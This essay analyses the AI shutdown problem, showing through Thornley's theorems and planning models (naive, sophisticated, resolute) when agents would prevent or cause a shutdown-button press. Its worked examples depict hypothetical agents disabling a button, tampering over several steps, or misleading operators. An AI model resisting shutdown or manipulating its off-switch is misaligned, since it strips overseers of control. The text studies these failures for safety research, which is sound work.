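# Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice in agents with a shutdown button

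## The shutdown problem and three models of planning

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable artificial agent that people can reliably turn off. Nate Soares and colleagues stated it in 2015, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has since put it in three clauses. The agent should

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
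3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

This is easy for a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because it has no information about an off-switch and no way to interfere with one, whatever it wants. It is harder for an agent that knows about its switch and can do something about it. Many goals are better served if the agent pursuing them keeps running, which gives the agent a reason to disable the switch, copy itself to another server or bargain with its operators. (It is enough that the agent acts as if it "knows" and "wants" things.) Clause 2 mentions causing as well as preventing shutdown because an agent that tries to get itself shut down also takes control of the button away from humans. Clause 3 is included because, as Thornley points out, developers might keep building useful agents that don't shut down on request if the only ones that did were useless.

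An agent that can influence its shutdown button has to decide whether to use that influence. The value of using it depends on what the agent will do afterwards, including which projects it would take up if it kept running and whether it would obey a shutdown signal. Its decision therefore depends on how it treats its own future choices. Decision theorists have developed several rules for this, mostly with human savers and addicts in mind. These rules, called planning models, take an agent from preferences over outcomes to choices in a sequence of decisions. Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that meet mild-looking conditions will often manipulate the button, and one of those conditions is that the agent follows a particular planning model.

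### Trees, plans and lotteries

An example with invented numbers introduces the terms. At nine o'clock, an agent can leave the wire to its shutdown button alone (Leave) or tamper with it (Prevent). At ten, its operators may press the button. The agent estimates the probability of a successful press at 0.5 if it leaves the wire alone and 0.1 if it tampers. After a successful press, it shuts down immediately. Otherwise, it chooses a large or small job for the rest of the day and shuts down in the evening.

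A decision tree shows this from left to right, with choice points where the agent acts, chance points whose outcomes the agent does not control, and end points. Thornley calls the situation at nine a shutdown-influencing state, and in his version the agent also has a third action, Cause, which raises the chance of a press. A trajectory is one complete route through the tree, a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down. The tree has six trajectories, including "leave, no press, large job". A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point that the plan could lead to. There are four plans, because the agent can leave the wire or tamper with it, and in either case can take the large job or the small one if no press comes.

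Each plan gives a lottery, which is an assignment of probabilities to trajectories. The plan to leave the wire alone and do the large job assigns 0.5 to early shutdown and 0.5 to a day of the large job. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so if the agent wrongly believes the wire is dead, its lotteries reflect that mistake.

Suppose the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected scores. It scores a day of the large job at 10, a day of the small job at 6 and early shutdown at 2, whatever it did at nine. Leaving the wire alone then has an expected score of 6 with the large job (half of 2 plus half of 10) and 4 with the small one. Tampering has an expected score of 9.2 with the large job and 5.6 with the small one.

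At nine, though, the agent can only pick Leave or Prevent, and which of these four lotteries it gets also depends on a choice it will make at ten. A planning model links the lotteries to the agent's choice at nine.

### Ulysses, four times

The usual illustration is Ulysses, whose ship must pass the island of the Sirens. He can order the crew to tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and decide, once he hears the singing, whether to sail on or stay on the island for good. In harbour, he would most like to sail past unbound and reach home, next to get home tied to the mast, and least to stay on the island. He also knows that the song will make him want to stay.

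A myopic agent judges each decision in isolation, without looking ahead. A myopic Ulysses dislikes the ropes, so he sails unbound. He doesn't consider the island until he reaches it, and then he stays there.

A naive chooser looks ahead and picks the plan that looks best now, assuming he will follow it, but then chooses afresh at each later decision. Ulysses compares all three outcomes, decides to sail past unbound and sets off. At the island he compares the options that remain, finds that staying now looks best, and stays. He had ranked this outcome last when he was in harbour, and he had all the information he needed to foresee it.

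Under sophisticated choice, Ulysses predicts what his later selves will choose and takes the best action given those predictions. He reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. He predicts that he would stay at the island if he sailed unbound, so he asks to be tied up. He leaves his favourite outcome out of the comparison because he has no way to bring it about.

A resolute Ulysses picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when a later step goes against his preferences at that time. He sails unbound, hears the song and wants to stay, but still goes home.

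Writers use the terms "naive" and "myopic" differently. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, treat them as two labels for one approach. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023), which brings the planning models into the debate about shutdown, distinguishes them. In that paper, a myopic agent needs no knowledge of the future, while a naive agent searches the whole decision tree at every step. Both agents choose the same way in the Ulysses case, which Steele and Stefánsson also describe, but they can choose differently when an agent has to give something up now for a later benefit. If a tool costs 1 unit today and will earn 5 tomorrow, a naive agent buys it and a myopic agent does not. The distinction matters here because tampering with a shutdown button often involves the same kind of trade-off.

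The subject goes back to the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagines a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time in the way that looks best today, and who is free to reconsider later. He argues that even if everything turns out as the person expected, the plan will generally no longer look best to him later, and he won't keep to it. The later literature calls this dynamic inconsistency. Strotz's "spendthrift" fails to notice the problem. Someone who does notice can bind himself in advance, or can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. According to Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, economists have typically interpreted this last kind of planning as a game between the "multiple selves" of one individual.

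Peter Hammond generalised the analysis in 1976. His standard example is a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but will prefer to continue after trying it. That work still concerned changing tastes in a world without risk. Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that the discussion moved only later to risky choices, where people can be inconsistent even if their tastes do not change. Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) belongs to that later stage and introduced resolute choice. Petersen remarks that writers on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resolute choice called "updatelessness".

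Resolute choice is the contested model. Strotz rejected it before it had a name, writing that it is not rational to keep obeying a plan merely because it was once the best if it is not the best now. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if an agent prefers, all things considered, to stay on the island, it is hard to see what choosing against that preference could mean. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent is still following its preferences. They also doubt that resolute choice, as its defenders mean it, applies to someone like Ulysses whose attitudes have changed. They suggest that the defenders may have a different kind of tree in mind, in which the agent is not free to choose by its current preferences at the later "choice points". This description fits a program whose later steps execute a stored plan better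 than it fits a sailor, so the objection seems weaker for artificial agents than for people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case on the other side, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person can keep the money without drinking the toxin. By the afternoon there is no reason to drink it, so a person who foresees this at midnight cannot sincerely intend to. A resolute person can, and ends up a million dollars better off. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that drinking the toxin is rational. Many others reject their view because it leads to this conclusion.

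In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito ran an experiment that classified people by planning model, using both their decisions and their evaluations. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. Steele and Stefánsson, like much of the literature, treat sophisticated choice as the rational standard, but a designer should not assume that people commonly choose that way.

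### When the models agree and when they part

In the wire example, agents of all three kinds tamper with the wire. A sophisticated agent first considers its choice at ten o'clock, predicts that it will take the large job, and then compares Leave at 6 with Prevent at 9.2. A naive agent compares all four plans, finds that the same plan is best at 9.2, and still wants the large job at ten. A resolute agent also adopts that plan and is never tempted to abandon it.

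The arithmetic shows why. Write *p* for the probability of a press and *u* for the agent's score. Then

value of a plan = *p* × *u*(early shutdown) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(job)

The job appears only in the last term, with a nonnegative weight, so whichever job is best at ten, taken by itself, is also part of the best plan at nine. The same holds in larger trees. If preferences are complete and stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility, each step of the best plan is still best when the agent reaches it, and naive, sophisticated and resolute agents choose the same actions, except when options tie. Hammond proved a converse in the 1980s. Assuming sophisticated choice, only an agent with such preferences can always plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. A myopic agent can choose differently from the other three. For example, it leaves the wire alone if tampering is a nuisance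 at nine and benefits the agent only after ten.

The formula assumes that *p* depends only on what the agent does at nine. Suppose instead that tampering is impossible and that the operators can foresee which job the agent will take. They press with probability 0.9 if it will take the large job and 0.1 if it will take the small one. Planning on the large job is now worth 2.8 and planning on the small one 5.6, although at ten, if there has been no press, the agent would still prefer the large job. A resolute agent plans the small job and does it. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the large job, so it expects the press. A naive agent plans the small job and expects only a 0.1 chance of shutdown, but it faces a 0.9 chance because the operators foresee, as it does not, that it will switch to the large job. Petersen's proof that naive choice is consistent under uncertainty therefore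 covers only cases where the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen notes that agents with complete preferences need the same restriction.

Apart from such cases, the models can part when the preferences themselves lack one of the properties listed above.

Preferences may change over time. Strotz's own case is discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. An agent might divide each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Offered a reward of 6 on day 10 or 10 on day 12, it prefers the later reward on day 0 (10/13 against 6/11) but the earlier one on day 10 (6 against 10/3). An agent that instead takes off a fixed 20 per cent for each day of waiting always prefers the later reward, because two extra days reduce 10 to 6.4, which is still more than 6. Strotz shows that when the weight on a future date depends on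 its distance from the present, only a constant discount rate guarantees that a person will later confirm the plan he made. However, Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, work out conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners act alike even though their tastes change.

Preferences may also depend on the available options. For example, an agent might prefer job A to job B while job C is available, but prefer B to A once C is gone. It will plan to take A, pass the point where it could have chosen C, and then find that it prefers B. Thornley's theorems exclude such agents through a condition called Option Set Independence, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same whatever other options are available. Preferences may also have gaps, where the agent prefers neither of two options and still has no preference after either one is slightly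 improved. An agent reasoning backward then cannot definitely predict which option its later self will pick.

The remaining property is independence. An agent satisfies it if, whenever it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise. The outcome the gambles share doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox, which Steele and Stefánsson present with a hundred numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on the rest. The second pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and nothing on the rest. People tend to choose the first. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 under either option, the second option guarantees $2,400, and people tend to choose it instead.

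In a sequential form of the version with the blank tickets, the chooser first learns whether the ticket lies between 35 and 100. If it does not, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Beforehand, she prefers the plan to gamble. When the choice comes, the blank tickets have been ruled out and one option is certain again, so she may well want the $2,400, even though her tastes have not changed. If she is naive, she plans to gamble and then takes the $2,400. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and would give something up in advance to have the gamble forced on her. If she is resolute, she gambles as planned. A chooser who would happily gamble at that point has no conflict here, but she does in the other version, where she planned on the guarantee. McClennen and others developed resolute choice largely to defend people with preferences like these from the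 charge that they defeat themselves.

### Imposed and self-executed shutdown

In the wire example, a press shuts the agent down at once. In Thornley's model, too, the button sends a signal that causes the agent to shut down, and the state in which someone has pressed it is an end point of the tree. This is imposed shutdown, and cutting the power is the clearest case. If the mechanism works, clause 1 is satisfied automatically. The agent still chooses how to act before a press and what to do if none comes, but it doesn't choose whether to obey.

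The agent may also have to carry out the shutdown itself. When a signal arrives, it must stop its own processes, hand over half-finished work and close down. On the tree, the end point after a press becomes a choice point with two branches, obeying and carrying on. Thornley excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent is perfectly responsive to its button. Without that assumption, clause 1 depends on a later choice, which the agent can predict, mispredict or settle in advance.

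The implications of the planning models here are inferred from their definitions, not taken from a published theorem, but a simple case closely follows the story of Ulysses. Suppose that in the morning an agent most prefers to work freely and obey any shutdown signal that comes. Its second choice is for the operators to install a power cut beyond its reach, which would hinder its work somewhat, and its last choice is to ignore a signal. Suppose also that once a signal comes, with the job nearly done, the agent will prefer to carry on. A naive agent declines the power cut and sincerely reports that it will obey, but then does not. A sophisticated agent foresees this and accepts the power cut, which turns self-executed shutdown into imposed shutdown. A resolute agent also declines the power cut, so in the morning it looks the same from the outside as the naive agent, but it obeys when the signal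 comes.

If the agent instead prefers from the start to carry on, its preferences are consistent and the three models again give the same result: the agent ignores the signal. With the numbers used earlier, it scores 10 for finishing the large job whether or not anyone presses the button, so Leave and Prevent are both worth 10. If tampering takes any effort, the agent leaves the wire alone, because disabling a button it will ignore gains it nothing. It therefore fully satisfies clause 2.

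## How the First Theorem depends on what the agent expects to do next

According to Thornley's First Theorem, roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. But whether an agent prefers to keep running depends on what it expects to do with the extra time, and sophisticated, naive and resolute planners can expect different things. Two agents with the same preferences can therefore meet every condition of the theorem while one resists shutdown and the other seeks it.

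### One decision, six conditions

The theorem concerns a single choice in a shutdown-influencing state. The agent takes one action at each timestep. It believes that someone will press the button at the next timestep with probability *f* if it chooses Prevent, *g* if it chooses Leave and *h* if it chooses Cause, where *f* < *g* < *h*. Prevent and Cause are attempts that can fail, so *f* may be above 0 and *h* below 1. In the next state, either the button is pressed and the agent shuts down immediately, or it is unpressed and the agent keeps running and chooses again.

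The three actions differ only in how likely they make these two states. Tampering uses no time or energy, and the agent's prospects in each state are the same whichever action led there. Thornley relaxes this assumption in his Third Theorem, which deals with manipulation that requires the agent to give something up.

For each action, the agent has a predicted pressed lottery, which it expects to get if a press follows, and a predicted unpressed lottery, which it expects to choose if no press follows. Lotteries range over whole trajectories, so the unpressed lottery covers everything the agent expects to happen until it shuts down.

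The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not change with the other options on offer.
2. Backward Induction: for each action it could take now and each state that could come next, the agent predicts which lottery it would then choose, or get without choosing. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each of its present actions gives.
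3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care whether anyone pressed the button.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to it. For example, it is indifferent between getting X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and getting them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.
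5. Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

Thornley also assumes that the agent never takes an action if it prefers another available action. This assumption is not in the list because it is part of his general framework, but a resolute agent can violate it.

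Given all this, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers a predicted unpressed lottery to the corresponding pressed one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

### The proof, step by step

Let pressed(Leave) be the pressed lottery that the agent predicts after Leave, and unpressed(Leave) the unpressed one, with the same notation for the other two actions. Suppose the agent prefers unpressed(Prevent) to pressed(Prevent).

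1. The agent is indifferent between the three pressed lotteries, and also between the three unpressed ones. By the definition of the setting, pressed(Prevent) and pressed(Leave) give the same probabilities to trajectories that match in everything except the action taken at the button. The third condition makes the agent indifferent between each matching pair, and the fourth extends this from trajectories to lotteries.
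2. The agent therefore also prefers unpressed(Leave) to pressed(Leave). This follows from Transitivity, because each of these lotteries ties with its counterpart after Prevent.
3. Now take two mixtures of pressed(Leave) and unpressed(Leave), one with probability *f* of the pressed lottery and the other with probability *g*. Since *f* is lower than *g*, the first mixture gives a better chance of the lottery that the agent prefers. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the first mixture.
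4. Replace the two ingredients of the first mixture with pressed(Prevent) and unpressed(Prevent). The agent is indifferent to the replacement, by step 1 and the fourth condition. So it prefers

   *f* × pressed(Prevent) + (1 − *f*) × unpressed(Prevent)

   to

   *g* × pressed(Leave) + (1 − *g*) × unpressed(Leave).

By similar reasoning, the agent also prefers the mixture for Prevent to the mixture for Cause, which has probability *h* of a press. By Backward Induction, it takes the three mixtures to be the lotteries that its three actions give, so it prefers the action Prevent to both Leave and Cause. Given the link between preference and choice, it never picks Leave or Cause, so it reliably picks Prevent.

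If the agent prefers the pressed lottery instead, the same steps lead to Cause.

The first four steps only rank lotteries. Backward Induction is first used at step 5, to link the lotteries to actions. But the agent's predictions matter from the beginning, because unpressed(Leave) is by definition the lottery that the agent predicts it would choose. Step 1 also requires the prediction to be the same after all three actions, so the theorem does not cover an agent that expects to work hard after leaving the button alone but to waste its time after tampering.

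Step 3 needs a strict preference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Better Chances in a weaker form, which requires only that a higher chance of the better lottery be at least as good as a lower chance. An agent could satisfy that version while being indifferent between any two uncertain mixtures of the same lotteries. If neither Prevent nor Cause were certain to work, such an agent would have no preference among the three actions, and we could not infer which it would choose.

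Better Chances also covers agents with no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries. Similar reasoning then shows that such an agent has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. Proposals to give agents preferential gaps are meant to produce such agents.

### What Backward Induction requires

Thornley asks of each of his conditions whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. He covers Backward Induction in one sentence. An agent that violated it "wouldn't think even one timestep ahead", and it is hard to see how such an agent could be useful.

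A myopic agent has no reason to tamper with the button, because the three actions available there lead to different results only at the next timestep. It also has no reason to do anything else for the sake of later benefits. Thornley remarks in a note that, because every action begins a new timestep, agents that cared only about the next one would look to humans as if they were "flailing wildly".

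The condition requires the agent to predict its next choice and to use that prediction to value its present actions. The prediction need not be correct. Lotteries reflect the agent's own beliefs, and Thornley adds that he is not supposing that the agent can see the future. A naive planner that wrongly predicts it will follow its plan, and values its present actions accordingly, meets the condition. So does a resolute planner that correctly expects to keep its plan.

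In decision theory, "backward induction" usually means the reasoning of a sophisticated chooser, which relies on correct forecasts. Because the First Theorem has a condition with this name, readers could take the theorem to be about sophisticated agents only. As worded, the condition is weaker. It also concerns only the agent's next choice and leaves open how the agent forms its beliefs about later choices. An agent could therefore be right about what it will do at the next timestep and naive about what it will do after that.

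One could object that a naive agent doesn't really predict anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson give naive Ulysses a decision table with three rows, one for each complete course of action, as if he could choose among all three in harbour. The table for sophisticated Ulysses has only two rows, for being tied up and for sailing unbound. His later choice appears in the columns as a fact about the world, with probability 1 that he will choose the Sirens and 0 that he will choose Ithaca. On this description, only sophisticated Ulysses predicts his own later choice.

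On the strict reading, both naive and resolute planners violate the condition. But then agents can violate it and still think ahead, since naive Ulysses plans as far as Ithaca. The strict reading also doesn't make these agents any safer. In a shutdown-influencing state, a naive planner still compares three mixtures of the button being pressed and its carrying on, and takes the action whose mixture it likes best. The looser reading, on which the agent acts as if it predicted that it would follow its plan, seems better. It also fits Thornley's framework, which attributes beliefs and preferences to agents in the same "as if" way.

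Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a principle for choices over time, citing Binmore (1987), but he does not develop this objection. His objections to the theorem are mainly about how an agent should respond when a human asks it to shut down. The planning models raise a different difficulty, because an agent can fully satisfy the condition without its preferences over outcomes determining what it will choose.

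### The same preferences, opposite actions

In an invented example, an agent is translating an archive of letters for a library. If someone presses its shutdown button now, a second system will finish the job from the agent's notes, an outcome the agent values at 5. The agent would prefer to keep running and finish the translation itself, which it values at 10. But its preferences will change as it works, much as the Sirens' song changes those of Ulysses. It will come to prefer rewriting the finished letters in an ornate style, which will spoil much of the work. By its present preferences, that outcome is worth only 2.

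Set *f*, *g* and *h* at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The value of an action is then

(probability of a press) × 5 + (probability of no press) × (value of the continuation that the agent predicts).

A sophisticated agent predicts the rewriting, so continuing is worth 2 to it. Prevent is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, Leave 3.5 and Cause 4.7, so the agent tries to get itself shut down before it can ruin the letters. A naive agent predicts that it will finish the translation, so continuing is worth 10 to it. Prevent is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, Leave 7.5 and Cause 5.5, so it resists shutdown. A resolute agent that adopts its plan at this point gets the same values and also resists.

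| Planner | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice | Expected value, given what it will really do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | Cause | 4.7 |
| Naive | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Prevent | 2.3 |
| Resolute | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Prevent | 9.5 |

All three agents meet the six conditions, and at the button they have the same preferences over trajectories. The sophisticated agent prefers the lottery it predicts if the button is pressed (5 against 2), so it chooses Cause. The naive and resolute agents prefer the lottery they predict if the button stays unpressed (10 against 5), so they choose Prevent.

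The naive and resolute agents behave the same way at the button but differ in the last column. Both prevent the button press. The resolute agent then finishes the translation, while the naive agent does something that it ranked below being shut down when it prevented the press. By its own standards at that time, the naive agent picked the worst of the three actions.

Thornley's framework gives the agent a single set of preferences and does not cover how they might change. The theorem still applies to the translator, because the proof uses only the preferences the agent has in the shutdown-influencing state.

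The planning model determines whether the agent resists or seeks shutdown here because the value of shutdown lies between the values of the two continuations. If shutdown were worth 1, all three agents would resist it, and if it were worth 12, all three would seek it. If the agent's preferences were not going to shift, even the sophisticated agent would expect the translation to be finished, so all three would resist shutdown.

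### Partial sophistication

An agent may also have some idea that it will stray from its plan without being sure of it. Let *q* be the probability that the agent gives to following its plan. The continuation is then worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 8*q*, and the three actions have these values:

- Prevent: 2.3 + 7.2*q*
- Leave: 3.5 + 4*q*
- Cause: 4.7 + 0.8*q*

The agent is the sophisticated translator when *q* is 0 and the naive one when *q* is 1. At *q* = 0.375, carrying on is worth as much as being pressed, and all three actions are worth exactly 5. The agent chooses Cause when *q* is below this threshold and Prevent when *q* is above it. The threshold is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), whatever the probabilities *f*, *g* and *h*. If the agent valued being pressed at 9 instead of 5, it would resist only if it were more than 87.5 per cent confident of following its plan.

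No value of *q* makes Leave the single best action. An action's value changes linearly with the probability of a press, so either the lowest available probability is best or the highest is, except at the one point where they tie. If either kind of tampering lowered an action's value by 0.4, the agent would leave the button alone for any *q* between 0.25 and 0.5, but the First Theorem's setting excludes such penalties.

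Since the choice depends on *q*, operators could reverse it without changing the agent's preferences. Suppose they saw earlier copies of the translator drift into rewriting, and they show the logs to the current one. If it believes the logs and lowers its *q* from 0.9 to 0.2, it stops resisting shutdown and starts trying to cause it. This also violates clause 2, even though the agent now predicts its own behavior more accurately.

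Economists have modelled partial sophistication in much the same way. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, study a monopolist whose customers differ in how well they foresee changes in their own tastes. The firm knows that a customer's tastes will change. The customer assigns some probability to her tastes staying the same, which is 1 if she is fully naive and 0 if she is fully sophisticated. She considers what she would choose in each case, judges both choices by her present tastes, and values the contract at the probability-weighted average. The expression 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) comes from the same calculation.

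Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6 for it. After one game, she will be willing to pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a promotion with the first game free and the option of ten more for $49.99. A fully naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to stop after the free game, and then buys the other ten. A fully sophisticated visitor pays $6 and plays once. Eliaz and Spiegler call the single free game the "imaginary" action and the eleven games the "real" one. The naive translator resists shutdown for the sake of an imaginary action in this sense.

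In their model, the probability reflects only the customer's doubt about her future tastes. An agent's *q* could also reflect doubt about its own resolve. A *q* of 0.6 is accurate for an agent that keeps its plans six times in ten, but is mostly naivety in an agent that never keeps them. Both agents choose Prevent and differ only in what they do afterwards.

Partial naivety seems to be common among people. In an experiment by Le Yaouanq, most participants had naive expectations about their later choices, and most of these were more realistically described as partially than completely naive. Hey and Lotito found that very few people are sophisticated, but they assigned each subject to a single model, so they may have missed people who half expect to change their minds.

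### Acting against a present preference

After the resolute translator has prevented the button from being pressed, its preferences have shifted, and it would now rather rewrite the letters. It finishes the translation anyway. In doing so, it takes an action that it disprefers at that moment, and Thornley's framework assumes that an agent never does this.

The proof uses this assumption only at step 6, for the choice at the button. The resolute translator made its plan at the button, so its choice there was the one it most preferred, and the theorem holds for it. The result can change if the agent arrives with an older plan. Suppose that the day before, it planned to leave the button alone. At the button it values Prevent at 9.5 and Leave at 7.5, but it chooses Leave because that was the plan, even though all six conditions hold and it prefers its unpressed lottery. An older plan could equally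 include tampering, so resoluteness alone does not make the agent safe.

Thornley tells designers that they can be sure an agent won't manipulate its button only if they are sure it violates at least one of his theorems' conditions. But a resolute agent following an older plan can satisfy all six conditions of the First Theorem and still not manipulate the button. For that theorem, the advice is correct only if the link between preference and choice also counts as a condition.

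Steele and Stefánsson's objection to resolute choice applies to this description. On their view, if an agent leaves the button alone because it planned to, it prefers trajectories in which it keeps its plans. This restores the link between preference and choice. But the agent now cares whether it chose Leave or Prevent even when everything else is equal, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The theorem therefore does not apply on either description.

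The second description does bring in a problem that Thornley raises about training agents to dislike tampering, which is that no simple formula defines what counts as manipulating a button. An agent trained not to block the button could still build a decoy, or use misleading arguments to talk its operators out of pressing it. How well a plan to "leave the button alone" works therefore depends on what the agent thinks that involves.

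### What holds for every planner

Given the agent's predictions, the ranking of lotteries in steps 1 to 4 depends only on its preferences. If an agent meets the other five conditions and prefers the continuation it predicts to having the button pressed, it prefers a lower chance of a press, whatever its planning model. Step 5 holds for sophisticated, naive and resolute agents, but not for myopic ones. Step 6 holds for the same three types, except for a resolute agent that is still following an earlier plan when it reaches the button.

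The planning model determines which continuation the agent predicts, so it can determine whether the agent resists shutdown or seeks it. Thornley's rough version of the theorem, that agents who prefer the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, leaves out this dependence. If "outcome" means what will really happen, the naive translator is a counterexample. It prevents the press even though leaving the button unpressed will lead to the rewriting, which it values less than being pressed. The precise version still holds because it refers to the lotteries the agent predicts.

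Changing an agent's planning model is therefore not a reliable way to stop it from interfering with its button. Thornley's Second Theorem, which concerns only preferences, suggests that useful agents with complete preferences will often prefer one of the two lotteries to the other. Making such an agent more sophisticated may change whether it tries to cause or prevent the button press, but it will usually still interfere.

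The planning model also limits what operators can learn from an agent's behaviour. If they catch an agent tampering to avoid a press, and it isn't just carrying out an older plan, they can infer that it expects to do something it values more than being shut down, but not that it will actually do it. Asking the agent about its plans won't tell them either, since a naive agent would sincerely say that it plans to finish the translation, even though it never will.

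## Plans that take several steps, and binding oneself to them

The First Theorem assumes that the agent can tamper with the shutdown button without using up any resources. Real tampering takes time, energy and computation that the agent could have used to pursue its goals, but Thornley argues that we can't rely on this to deter it. His Third Theorem is roughly that an agent patient enough to be useful will in some cases prefer to achieve less at an early timestep in order to influence whether someone presses the button at a later one.

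The theorem is about preferences between whole trajectories, but disabling a button may take several steps, and the agent chooses again at each one. An agent can prefer the trajectory in which it finishes disabling the button and still give up halfway. Whether it gives up depends on how it plans.

### What the Third Theorem proves

Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of utilities, one for each timestep, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. In the trajectory (6, 2, shutdown), the agent gets 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third because someone has pressed the button. This notation depends on Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at every timestep and the button press comes at the same time. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity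 and Completeness. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them.

The remaining assumption is patience. The theorem applies wherever the agent would give up some utility early for a larger gain later, and would turn down some extra utility early to avoid a larger loss later. This is a much weaker requirement than perfect patience, which means not caring in what order utilities arrive.

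Suppose an agent can get 5 at each of two timesteps. It prefers (3, 8) to (5, 5), and (5, 5) to (7, 2), with everything after the second timestep the same in all three. We can then compare (5, 5) with (5, shutdown), in which someone presses the button at the second timestep.

- If the agent prefers (5, 5), then by Transitivity it also prefers (3, 8) to (5, shutdown). It would give up 2 at the first timestep to avoid the press at the second.
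- If the agent prefers (5, shutdown), then it also prefers (5, shutdown) to (7, 2). It would give up 2 at the first timestep to have someone press the button at the second.
- If the agent is indifferent, both results follow.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent with such a gap between (5, 5) and (5, shutdown) might also have no preference between (3, 8) and (5, shutdown). In that case, it would have no reason to accept 3 instead of 5 at first in order to run longer.

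A more patient agent will sacrifice more for the same later gain. The agent above gives up 2 for a later gain of 3. A more patient one might give up 2.5, and a perfectly patient one would give up anything less than 3.

Thornley's example is an agent that gets a utility of 1 for each fact it discovers. He suggests that, to be even minimally useful, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at timestep 2 to discovering 50 at timestep 1. It therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown). He also supposes that the agent is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown), which differ only by an idle timestep before shutdown. By Transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It would therefore give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to prevent the button being pressed at timestep 2 and discover 101 facts then.

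Thornley also uses the theorem to argue against training agents to dislike tampering. An agent would have to overcome this dislike to tamper, and patient agents are sometimes willing to make large sacrifices. A dislike strong enough to prevent tampering throughout training might be too weak in deployment if the agent finds a far better opportunity than any it met before.

The Third Theorem does not assume Backward Induction, and its conclusion is only about preferences. Thornley writes only that the result "suggests" a willingness to spend resources. In the facts example, the agent can easily act on its preference, because it makes its whole sacrifice at timestep 1 and at timestep 2 only has to discover facts, which it wants to do anyway. A longer scheme may require another sacrifice after the first. If the agent's preferences are complete and stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility,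 it will still want to make that sacrifice when the time comes. Otherwise it may not.

### A scheme that looks good only at the start

Human impatience is often unstable in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychological research suggesting that the value people and other animals place on a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so they can switch from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one. Someone who wants to save for retirement may prefer one last indulgence each time she could put money aside, and so never save.

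In a simple model of this, the agent counts utility at the present timestep in full and halves all later utility, however distant. Economists call the general form quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In an invented example, an agent's operators will press its shutdown button before timestep 3 unless the agent disables the button first. Preparing to disable it gives the agent a utility of -1 at timestep 1, perhaps because the agent has to find out which process handles the signal. Disabling it gives -6 at timestep 2. If the agent is still running at timestep 3, it gets 10. If it does nothing, it gets 0 at every timestep.

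At timestep 1, the agent values the whole plan at

−1 + ½ × (−6 + 10) = +1,

which is better than 0. At timestep 2, the cost of disabling the button has become a present cost, so the agent counts it in full. Disabling the button is now worth

−6 + ½ × 10 = −1,

which is worse than stopping. The agent has learned nothing new between the two timesteps, so this is a case of dynamic inconsistency.

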